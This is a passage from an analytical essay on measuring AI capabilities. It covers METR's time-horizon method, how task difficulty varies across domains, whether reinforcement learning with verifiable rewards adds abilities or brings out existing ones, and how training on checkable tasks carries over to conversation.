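Some tasks may be harder in themselves for several reasons. Some take many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Other tasks depend on knowledge that people rarely write down, such as which of a company's old customers dislike phone calls. Feedback can also be slow in ways that a bigger training budget can't fix. A forester who plants trees further apart than usual may wait decades to find out whether it was a good idea.

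To test this view, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' own results. If we call a task hard because models fail at it, we can't then use its difficulty to explain why they fail.

### Three measures of difficulty

Two measures of a task's difficulty are how long it takes people and what share of them succeed. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan gave an example in which the two measures give different results. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long, but far fewer people can solve the equation.

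Filan's guest, David Rein of METR, prefers to measure difficulty by working time rather than by the share of people who succeed. He pointed out that models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, yet often struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. The share of people who succeed mainly reflects how much expertise a task needs, which many benchmarks already test. Rein thinks working time among people with that expertise more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires. The share also depends heavily on which people are asked, and people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as getting bored or never having used a particular tool.

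For a benchmark on which people succeeded 72% of the time, METR combined the two measures by dividing the working times by 0.72, so a two-minute task counted as nearly three minutes.

A third measure is how much data or computation any learner would need. This is closest to what people mean when they call a task hard in itself. For example, a lock with ten dials, each with four positions, has 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial on the same lock clicks when it reaches the right position, 40 tries are enough, because the feedback comes sooner.

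Filan described a more general version by the researcher Cassidy Laidlaw. The first round finds the best move at each point if every later move is random. The next round finds the best move if later moves follow this improved strategy, and so on. As Filan remembered the result, the number of rounds needed is a very good predictor of how well reinforcement learning works.

This kind of measure needs a precise scoring rule, which most jobs lack. It also depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who knows half of the lock's combination needs at most 1,024 tries, even without clicks. Pretraining gives a model a similar head start on some tasks, and a developer can add "clicks" by rewarding partial progress. So even this measure depends partly on developers' choices.

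### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method relies on working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

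Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes, because the slowest time raises it more. For 21 tasks, METR had no suitable successful attempt and estimated the length instead.

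Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve, but with a difficulty estimated from models' scores instead of the logarithm of human time.

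Suppose a model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. These rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon is midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the horizon is two doublings above 15 minutes, at 60 minutes. The odds of success are 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 to 1, for the short tasks and the reverse for the long ones. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore falls from 1.2 to −1.2 over four doublings, or by 0.6 per doubling, which is the value of β. The curve then predicts 65% success on half-hour tasks and 35% on two-hour tasks. For 80% success, tasks can take no more than about 12 minutes.

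Real models show a similar gap between the length of tasks they can complete half the time and the length they can complete reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but about 15 minutes at 80%.

### How well human time predicts success

The logarithm of the time humans took on a task accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate (a correlation of 0.91). However, the tasks ranged from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate tasks that far apart. Averaging over many models also raises the correlation, because it removes much of the noise in their results.

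Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third. A 50% success rate at some length therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that METR's curve doesn't account for this variation and so overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten.

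Part of the variation comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They counted how many of 16 features, such as novelty or a need to coordinate in real time, each of the longer tasks had. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. But models improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, which would be unexpected if messiness set a firm limit.

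How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software, because the staff knew the code. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

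METR's curve doesn't show why longer tasks are harder. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The curve, with β at 0.6, gives 35% and 23%. Models may recover from mistakes or get past the riskiest part early, or four-hour tasks may be different kinds of task from one-hour tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that success rates at the end of tasks reveal how failures build up only if the start of a long task is like a whole short one, and that assumption failed in a controlled experiment.

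### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's later data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and related it to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

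The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly harder for models than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold advance. Nguyen and Fithian's curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures when they tested both on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the improvement came from models of about GPT-4's generation, whose horizons fall in the flat region.

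They don't explain the flat region. People may spend much of a 20-minute task reading documentation and typing, which are easy for a model. METR notes that models often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. In that case, the time people take overstates the difficulty of tasks that are long only because people read and type slowly. The flat region could also be an accident of which tasks METR included.

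Either way, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that human time predicts difficulty well over METR's software tasks as a whole.

### The same length in different domains

In July 2025 METR applied its method to benchmarks in other areas. Many of these benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and some had only an overall score for each model, so METR often had to estimate task lengths or assume that β was 0.6. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives these approximate results for the best models at the time.

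| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (about 3 for Mock AIME) |
| Science questions | GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
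| Operating a computer or a website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter than the above | similar to the above |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance records | not comparable | about 20 months |

A model that could do software tasks lasting well over an hour could therefore manage only a minute or two of clicking through ordinary programs. Computer use was improving about as fast as performance on software tasks but was roughly two years behind. The difference was just as large for physical work. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (January 2026) that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

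In some areas length hardly mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't involve many more steps than one about a short video. Video length is also a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer, since a person can skip through the video.

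Newer results for computer use allow the same comparison. *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark XLANG Lab released in June 2026, contains 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered over several programs. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks and 83.5% of those in a checked version of the original benchmark.

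If we treat every task as having its benchmark's median length, we can estimate a curve from those two scores, as in the worked example. It has a slope (β) of about 0.53 and a horizon of about 17 minutes. The slope is close to METR's 0.6 for software, but the horizon is much shorter. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is about 40 times as long, so the gap seems to have been about as wide in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

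This estimate is very rough. XLANG Lab deliberately included features that cause trouble for agents, such as emails that arrive halfway through and change the task. Those features probably explain part of the fall from 83.5% to 20.6%, in which case length alone matters less than the estimated slope suggests. Human difficulty was also an imperfect guide within the new benchmark, where tasks that people found easy were often hard for agents. The software figure is probably out of date, since models are rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

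### Length and success in ordinary jobs

The relationship between task length and success is much weaker in a broad survey of office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had 41 models attempt more than 6,000 job tasks that involve text. Workers with relevant experience made more than 60,000 judgements of whether a manager would accept an answer without edits.

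A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. If models succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks, for example, they should succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

The difference doesn't seem to be between software and everything else. In the survey, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, almost the same as for management (−0.28), and there was no clear relationship for legal and healthcare work. METR found that even among freelance programming jobs, the price, which should roughly follow the hours worked, didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

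Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. METR's data includes tasks of a few seconds that models nearly always get right, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed the slope only to −0.99. Workers may also have misjudged how long tasks take, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain it. The researchers think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while most job tasks can be done acceptably in many ways.

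The survey's format may be another reason. Each task had to fit into a single prompt, and models could answer in no more than 700 words. A real 20-hour assignment usually involves files, colleagues and several drafts. If the survey removed most of that, its long tasks were easier than their times suggest, and the flat slope is weaker evidence against length as a measure of difficulty.

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well within METR's software tasks, but not within all software work, and it clearly fails as a common scale across domains. Even work close to METR's subjects may not fit on the same scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's data, are 33 times what OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times what Google reports. If Moss is right about the tenfold overstatement, much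 of that gap comes from METR's statistics rather than from harder work inside the companies.

### What the pattern means for selection and difficulty

Tasks that take people equally long can be easy for models in one domain and very hard in another, so something other than length must cause the difference. Developers may have trained models less in the harder domain, or the tasks there may be difficult in a way that human working time doesn't measure. For example, a task may require seeing a screen precisely, which people do so easily that it adds almost nothing to their time.

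The fall in success on longer software tasks fits the difficulty view better, because it happens even though software gets more training than almost any other kind of work. But developers may also have trained less on long tasks, because each attempt takes longer to run and check. DeepSeek had that problem with software repairs when it trained R1.

Supporters of the selection view can make the same reply about whole domains, arguing that models lag at computer use because developers put less into it. This reply is worth taking seriously. Rein said that METR chose software partly because developers focus on it, and he accepted that this could make models look more capable than they are elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and can check automatically. Kwa adds that anything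 a program can grade can become a training environment, which makes it hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overstate models' abilities.

The history of computer use partly supports this reply. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. By the 2026 results, this problem, which could have looked like a basic limit of language models on these tasks, had largely gone. Agents controlled the screen well but failed because they lost track of instructions, missed new information or guessed when they should have asked the user.

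Slow progress in driving is harder to explain by a lack of effort. Tesla has worked on self-driving for many years and collects data from its customers' cars, but METR found a doubling time of about 20 months, several times longer than in software. Driving is difficult partly because rare events matter and errors can cause serious harm. But Tesla's system isn't a general language model, and nobody knows how fast it would have improved with the methods and money that went into coding.

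### Equal effort on different tasks

Developers didn't train finished models equally for each domain, so comparing those models can't show whether they do worse in a domain because its tasks are harder or because they got less training in it. To separate the two, researchers could choose two sets of tasks, say in programming and computer use, that take people the same time and have equally reliable verifiers. They would then train one copy of the same model on each set and test each copy on new tasks of the kind it was trained on.

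The two sets should also start with similar success rates, well above zero. Otherwise one set might look impossible to learn only because the model never produced a right answer for the verifier to reward.

Suppose both copies begin at 20%. If both reach 60% after the same amount of training, the usual gap between the domains probably comes from developers neglecting computer use. If the programming copy reaches 60% but the computer-use copy stops improving at 30%, even with several times as much training, that would strongly support the view that computer use is harder in itself. If the computer-use copy reaches 60% more slowly, that would suggest only that computer use takes more training but can reach the same level.

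"Equal effort" could mean an equal number of attempts or an equal amount of computing. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark, so a fixed budget of calls would allow only about a tenth as many attempts at the longer tasks. Giving both sets of tasks the same number of attempts would show how much a model learns from each attempt. A company deciding where to spend its money needs to know which skill takes less computing to acquire, and finding that out would require giving both sets the same computing budget.

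Pretraining would still favour programming, since the web contains a lot of code and few records of people moving a mouse. Researchers could correct for that by training small models from scratch on equal amounts of both kinds of data, as Bhatia did with a single puzzle. But small models may fail at long tasks for reasons that don't apply to large ones, and only a few companies could afford to repeat the experiment with a model as large as GPT-6 Astra.

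## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can solve it, but not reliably. RLVR might only make such rare successes regular, or it might also teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

If RLVR only makes existing skills more reliable, pretraining largely determines what a model can become good at, and automatic checking explains less about where models are strong than Wei's law suggests. A developer who wanted a new strength would have to change the pretraining text, because training on more checkable problems wouldn't create it. If RLVR also adds skills, training with a good verifier can produce strengths that the model did not get from pretraining.

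### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves in 1% of its attempts has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers (at least k of them), count the number c that are correct, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contains a correct one:

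pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose one of four answers is correct. The four answers form six pairs, three of which include the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula gives 44%. The simpler formula's estimates are too low on average, while the formula with C is unbiased.

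When k is large, pass@k depends little on reliability. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@256 of 99.4%, so raising its success rate to 99% barely changes the figure, even though the improvement would matter greatly to a user. If RLVR only improves reliability, the trained model's lead over its base model should disappear as k grows.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR lose their lead over their base models when both get many attempts at each problem. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested programming problems, and mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better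 on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

In another experiment, the model's success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find good lines of reasoning more often but narrows the range it explores. They also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that stronger model's worked answers. It outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested, so the test can detect new ability.

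*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
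| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The gaps at 256 attempts amount to no more than two problems, so the base models had drawn level but not clearly pulled ahead.

Factual recall is an even clearer case of bringing out an existing ability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models with up to 72 billion parameters better at answering factual questions directly. Rewards for answering one set of questions can hardly teach a model the answers to unrelated ones, so it must have learned most of those facts in pretraining.

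Part of the improvement in mathematics comes from finishing answers within the token limit, not from better reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they had started from, on physics and mathematics problems. Under tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished its answer. With higher limits, the gain came mostly from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the cases where the reverse happened. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% held up after more sampling or a close reading. But nearly all of the starting models had already learned to reason at length, many of them by distillation, so the study provides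 little evidence about what RLVR adds to a model straight from pretraining.

### What changes in the answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 from reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

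The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model and then checked its work. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's output by a fixed rule, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had probably learned when a check was useful, which is harder to copy than the habit of checking.

Combining the two models gave a pass@256 of 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. So a model can benefit from most of what it learns through RLVR while losing less variety.

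Changing 4% of tokens can have a large effect because changes in probability compound over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 20 points at which the model must choose the right approach. If the base model chooses correctly 30% of the time at each point, it will get all 20 right about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now reach a solution that nobody could in practice have got by sampling from the base model. On long problems, making existing skills more reliable can therefore amount to adding an ability.

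### Evidence of new solutions

ProRL, a 2025 project, was an early response to Yue and colleagues. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), ProRL's developers claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. Yang tested a later model from the project, ProRL v2, and found that its entire gain on physics came from finishing within the token limit. However, Yang's strict definition of a new solution excludes problems on which the starting model was never right but sometimes reached that limit. If these counted, ProRL v2's gain from new solutions would be 6.7 points. Across the models in Yang's study, the number of training steps correlated only weakly with new solutions (0.13), so long training doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

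Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue more convincingly, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, that a model can gain new solutions even as its pass@256 falls. One success in eight attempts at a problem suggests a success rate of around one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems that it could solve before.

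They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary RLVR. The model lost a larger number of other problems over the same period. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. But when the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. (Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such problems, but this version penalised wrong answers even when all eight were wrong.)

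A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 30-question 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the refined version scored within half a point of the base model. RLVR can evidently add some solutions, but these experiments don't show it adding many.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports larger gains from a more artificial experiment, in which the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. They pretrained a tiny model on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RLVR at various levels of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

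On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RLVR improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond those the model had been trained on before, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, with gains of up to 42%. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard gave no such gains. RLVR could carry the skill over to another type of story, such as one about a school instead of a zoo, if that type made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1% or less.

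These results are consistent with both sides of the dispute. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where a base model given enough attempts has little room to improve. Many of the studies that report new abilities used unfamiliar tasks.

The choice of training problems also seems to matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills made models much better at each skill but often not at problems that combined them. For example, models trained to find common divisors and roots of polynomials didn't improve at problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which solving one requires the answer to the other. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 78.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 58.5% for one trained on single problems. These are average scores, so they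 don't show whether the model could sometimes solve these chains before this training.

Two other studies report new abilities, but they tested only fairly small values of k, and a lead there can disappear at larger values. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information that did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when applied after imitation training. The larger model in the table above also solved more problems in four attempts (42.6%) than its base model did in sixteen, and it was well ahead at 16 and 64 attempts, but the base model caught up by 256.

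Help from a stronger model has a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, trained them with RLVR, and repeated the process twice. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas presumably came from the stronger model's solutions, so the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. It also suggests that a developer can get past the limits of pretraining with a small amount of well-chosen data.

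### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k doesn't always mean that the model can solve the problem, because one of its k answers may be right by chance. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to 23% of the questions within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. Lucky guesses are likely to help base models more than trained ones because base models' answers vary more. In 16 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers, and the trained one gave 8.0.

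Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of the six AIME problems that they could judge. The sample is small, but they saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing may move the crossover to a smaller k, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

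The test is informative only when k, the number of attempts, is small enough that making and checking them all would be practical. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every correct proof.

### Rewards that contain no information

If RLVR mostly brings out existing skills, it might work even with a bad verifier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

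| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

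Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to reason through problems, though it can't run the code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% afterwards, whatever the reward. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If those two rates had stayed the same, the increase in code would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 57.6%. That increase of about 8 points is well under half of the gain from random rewards, so other things must have changed as well.

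A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction because GRPO caps each update. The rewards themselves should cancel out over many answers, but the cap's effect doesn't, and it tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This happened to be useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Some of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model's starting score depended heavily on the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could raise it a lot.

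### Contaminated mathematics problems

Contamination may also explain the Qwen results. If a model saw the test questions in pretraining, almost any training that makes it more decisive might help it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how false rewards may switch Qwen models from reasoning to memorised answers. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, though better reasoning could also produce that change.

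Newer questions allow a more direct check for recall. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better, while random and wrong rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each exam is short, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but we would expect this pattern if recall produced much of the earlier gain.

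Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments with training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's answers are.

Contamination could also distort the comparisons at large k, because a base model that has partly memorised an answer may produce it once in 256 attempts. RLVR would then seem to add nothing, even if it had taught the model to work out the answer. The risk is lower for the programming problems that Yue and colleagues used, some of which dated from as late as January 2025. But Qwen models dominate this research, so general conclusions require results from other model families too.

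### From small open models to frontier training

Most of these experiments trained models with at most 32 billion parameters, and only briefly. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps, Shao and colleagues for 300, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues chose a model from step 460. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Shao and colleagues say their conclusion applies only to the amounts of computing that open projects use.

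In a larger experiment, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters. They report that the model first became able to solve more problems ("discovery"), then went through a long phase of becoming more reliable at them ("sharpening"). It also reached a higher level than a similar model with 104 billion parameters, so what pretraining provides still matters a great deal at that size.

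Outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading commercial models because the companies generally keep their base models private. The small experiments probably underestimate the effect of RLVR on those models. Frontier developers train on longer tasks, where small improvements at each step compound, and they can keep adding problems just beyond the model's current ability. The proofs of 2026 are far longer than exam answers, and it seems very unlikely that anyone could have found them by sampling a base model a few hundred times.

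For short problems in well-covered subjects, the evidence favours the view that RLVR mainly brings out existing skills. It can add new ones where the model has some relevant background and the practice problems are slightly too hard for it. Pretraining therefore limits where RLVR can help, but RLVR still matters because most benchmarks and nearly all users judge a model by its first answer. A skill that works only once in 256 attempts looks like a weakness in a capability profile, and RLVR can turn it into a strength.

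## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

Experiments on small models and figures from real work at AI companies both suggest that practice on checkable tasks such as mathematics improves some other skills but not all. The less these gains carry over, the more developers' choice of training tasks explains where models are weak. If practice on mathematics made a model better at everything, developers could train on whatever is easiest to check and still end up with a good conversationalist or research assistant.

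### Changing the problems and the reward separately

Developers usually use RLVR for mathematics and code, and RLHF for conversation, so comparing the two methods can't show whether a difference comes from the problems or the scoring. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the answers, and the reward model wasn't given the right answer. The learning algorithm was the same throughout.

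| Prompts | Scored by | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
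| Chat | reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The last two columns measure open-ended conversation, with a language model as judge.

Training on mathematics with a verifier clearly improved conversation. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, although the training included no chat requests and no reward for a helpful tone. Chat training raised the score from the same starting point to 61.2%, so mathematics produced about 45% of the gain that chat did. On Arena-Hard, mathematics produced 71% of the gain from chat training.

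The model trained on mathematics must have learned something more useful than the form of an answer. Yin and colleagues also tried imitation training on 5,000 chat conversations, which should teach form at least as well, and the AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6%. Some of the improvement from mathematics could still be superficial, because a base model has learned to continue text, and any training that gets it to answer the question and then stop might impress a judge.

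Training on more checkable problems didn't close the rest of the gap. Another team used a verifier to train General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size, on 230,000 questions from many subjects, and it scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. With more chat prompts, by contrast, the score kept rising, from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, though the larger sets also came with more training steps.

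The likely reason is that a verifier checks only the final answer. Two solutions that reach the same correct number get the same reward, even if one is clear and the other confusing. A reward model can score the clear one higher, but this matters only when the prompt leaves room for answers to differ. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added just 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the training prompts were competition mathematics, compared with 12.7 when they were questions from many subjects.

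Length doesn't explain the lead of the models trained with a reward model, although they did write longer answers, which reward models tend to score higher. AlpacaEval's score already corrects for length, and when Yin and colleagues also corrected for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, chat training still led by 77.0% to 62.8%.

The choice of judge affects the scores much more. Yin and colleagues had used an older Qwen model as the judge. When they had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same answers, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9% for mathematics training and 21.9% for chat training. Chat training was still well ahead, so the ranking of the two is much more reliable than the 45% figure. Gemini did not judge the base model, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9% came from practising mathematics.

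### Better mathematics without a verifier

The same experiment fits Wei's law poorly. Chat training raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training with a verifier. The share of problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the gain did not come only from tidier answers. Programming scores rose by about 24 points with either kind of training, although the mathematics collection contained almost no programming.

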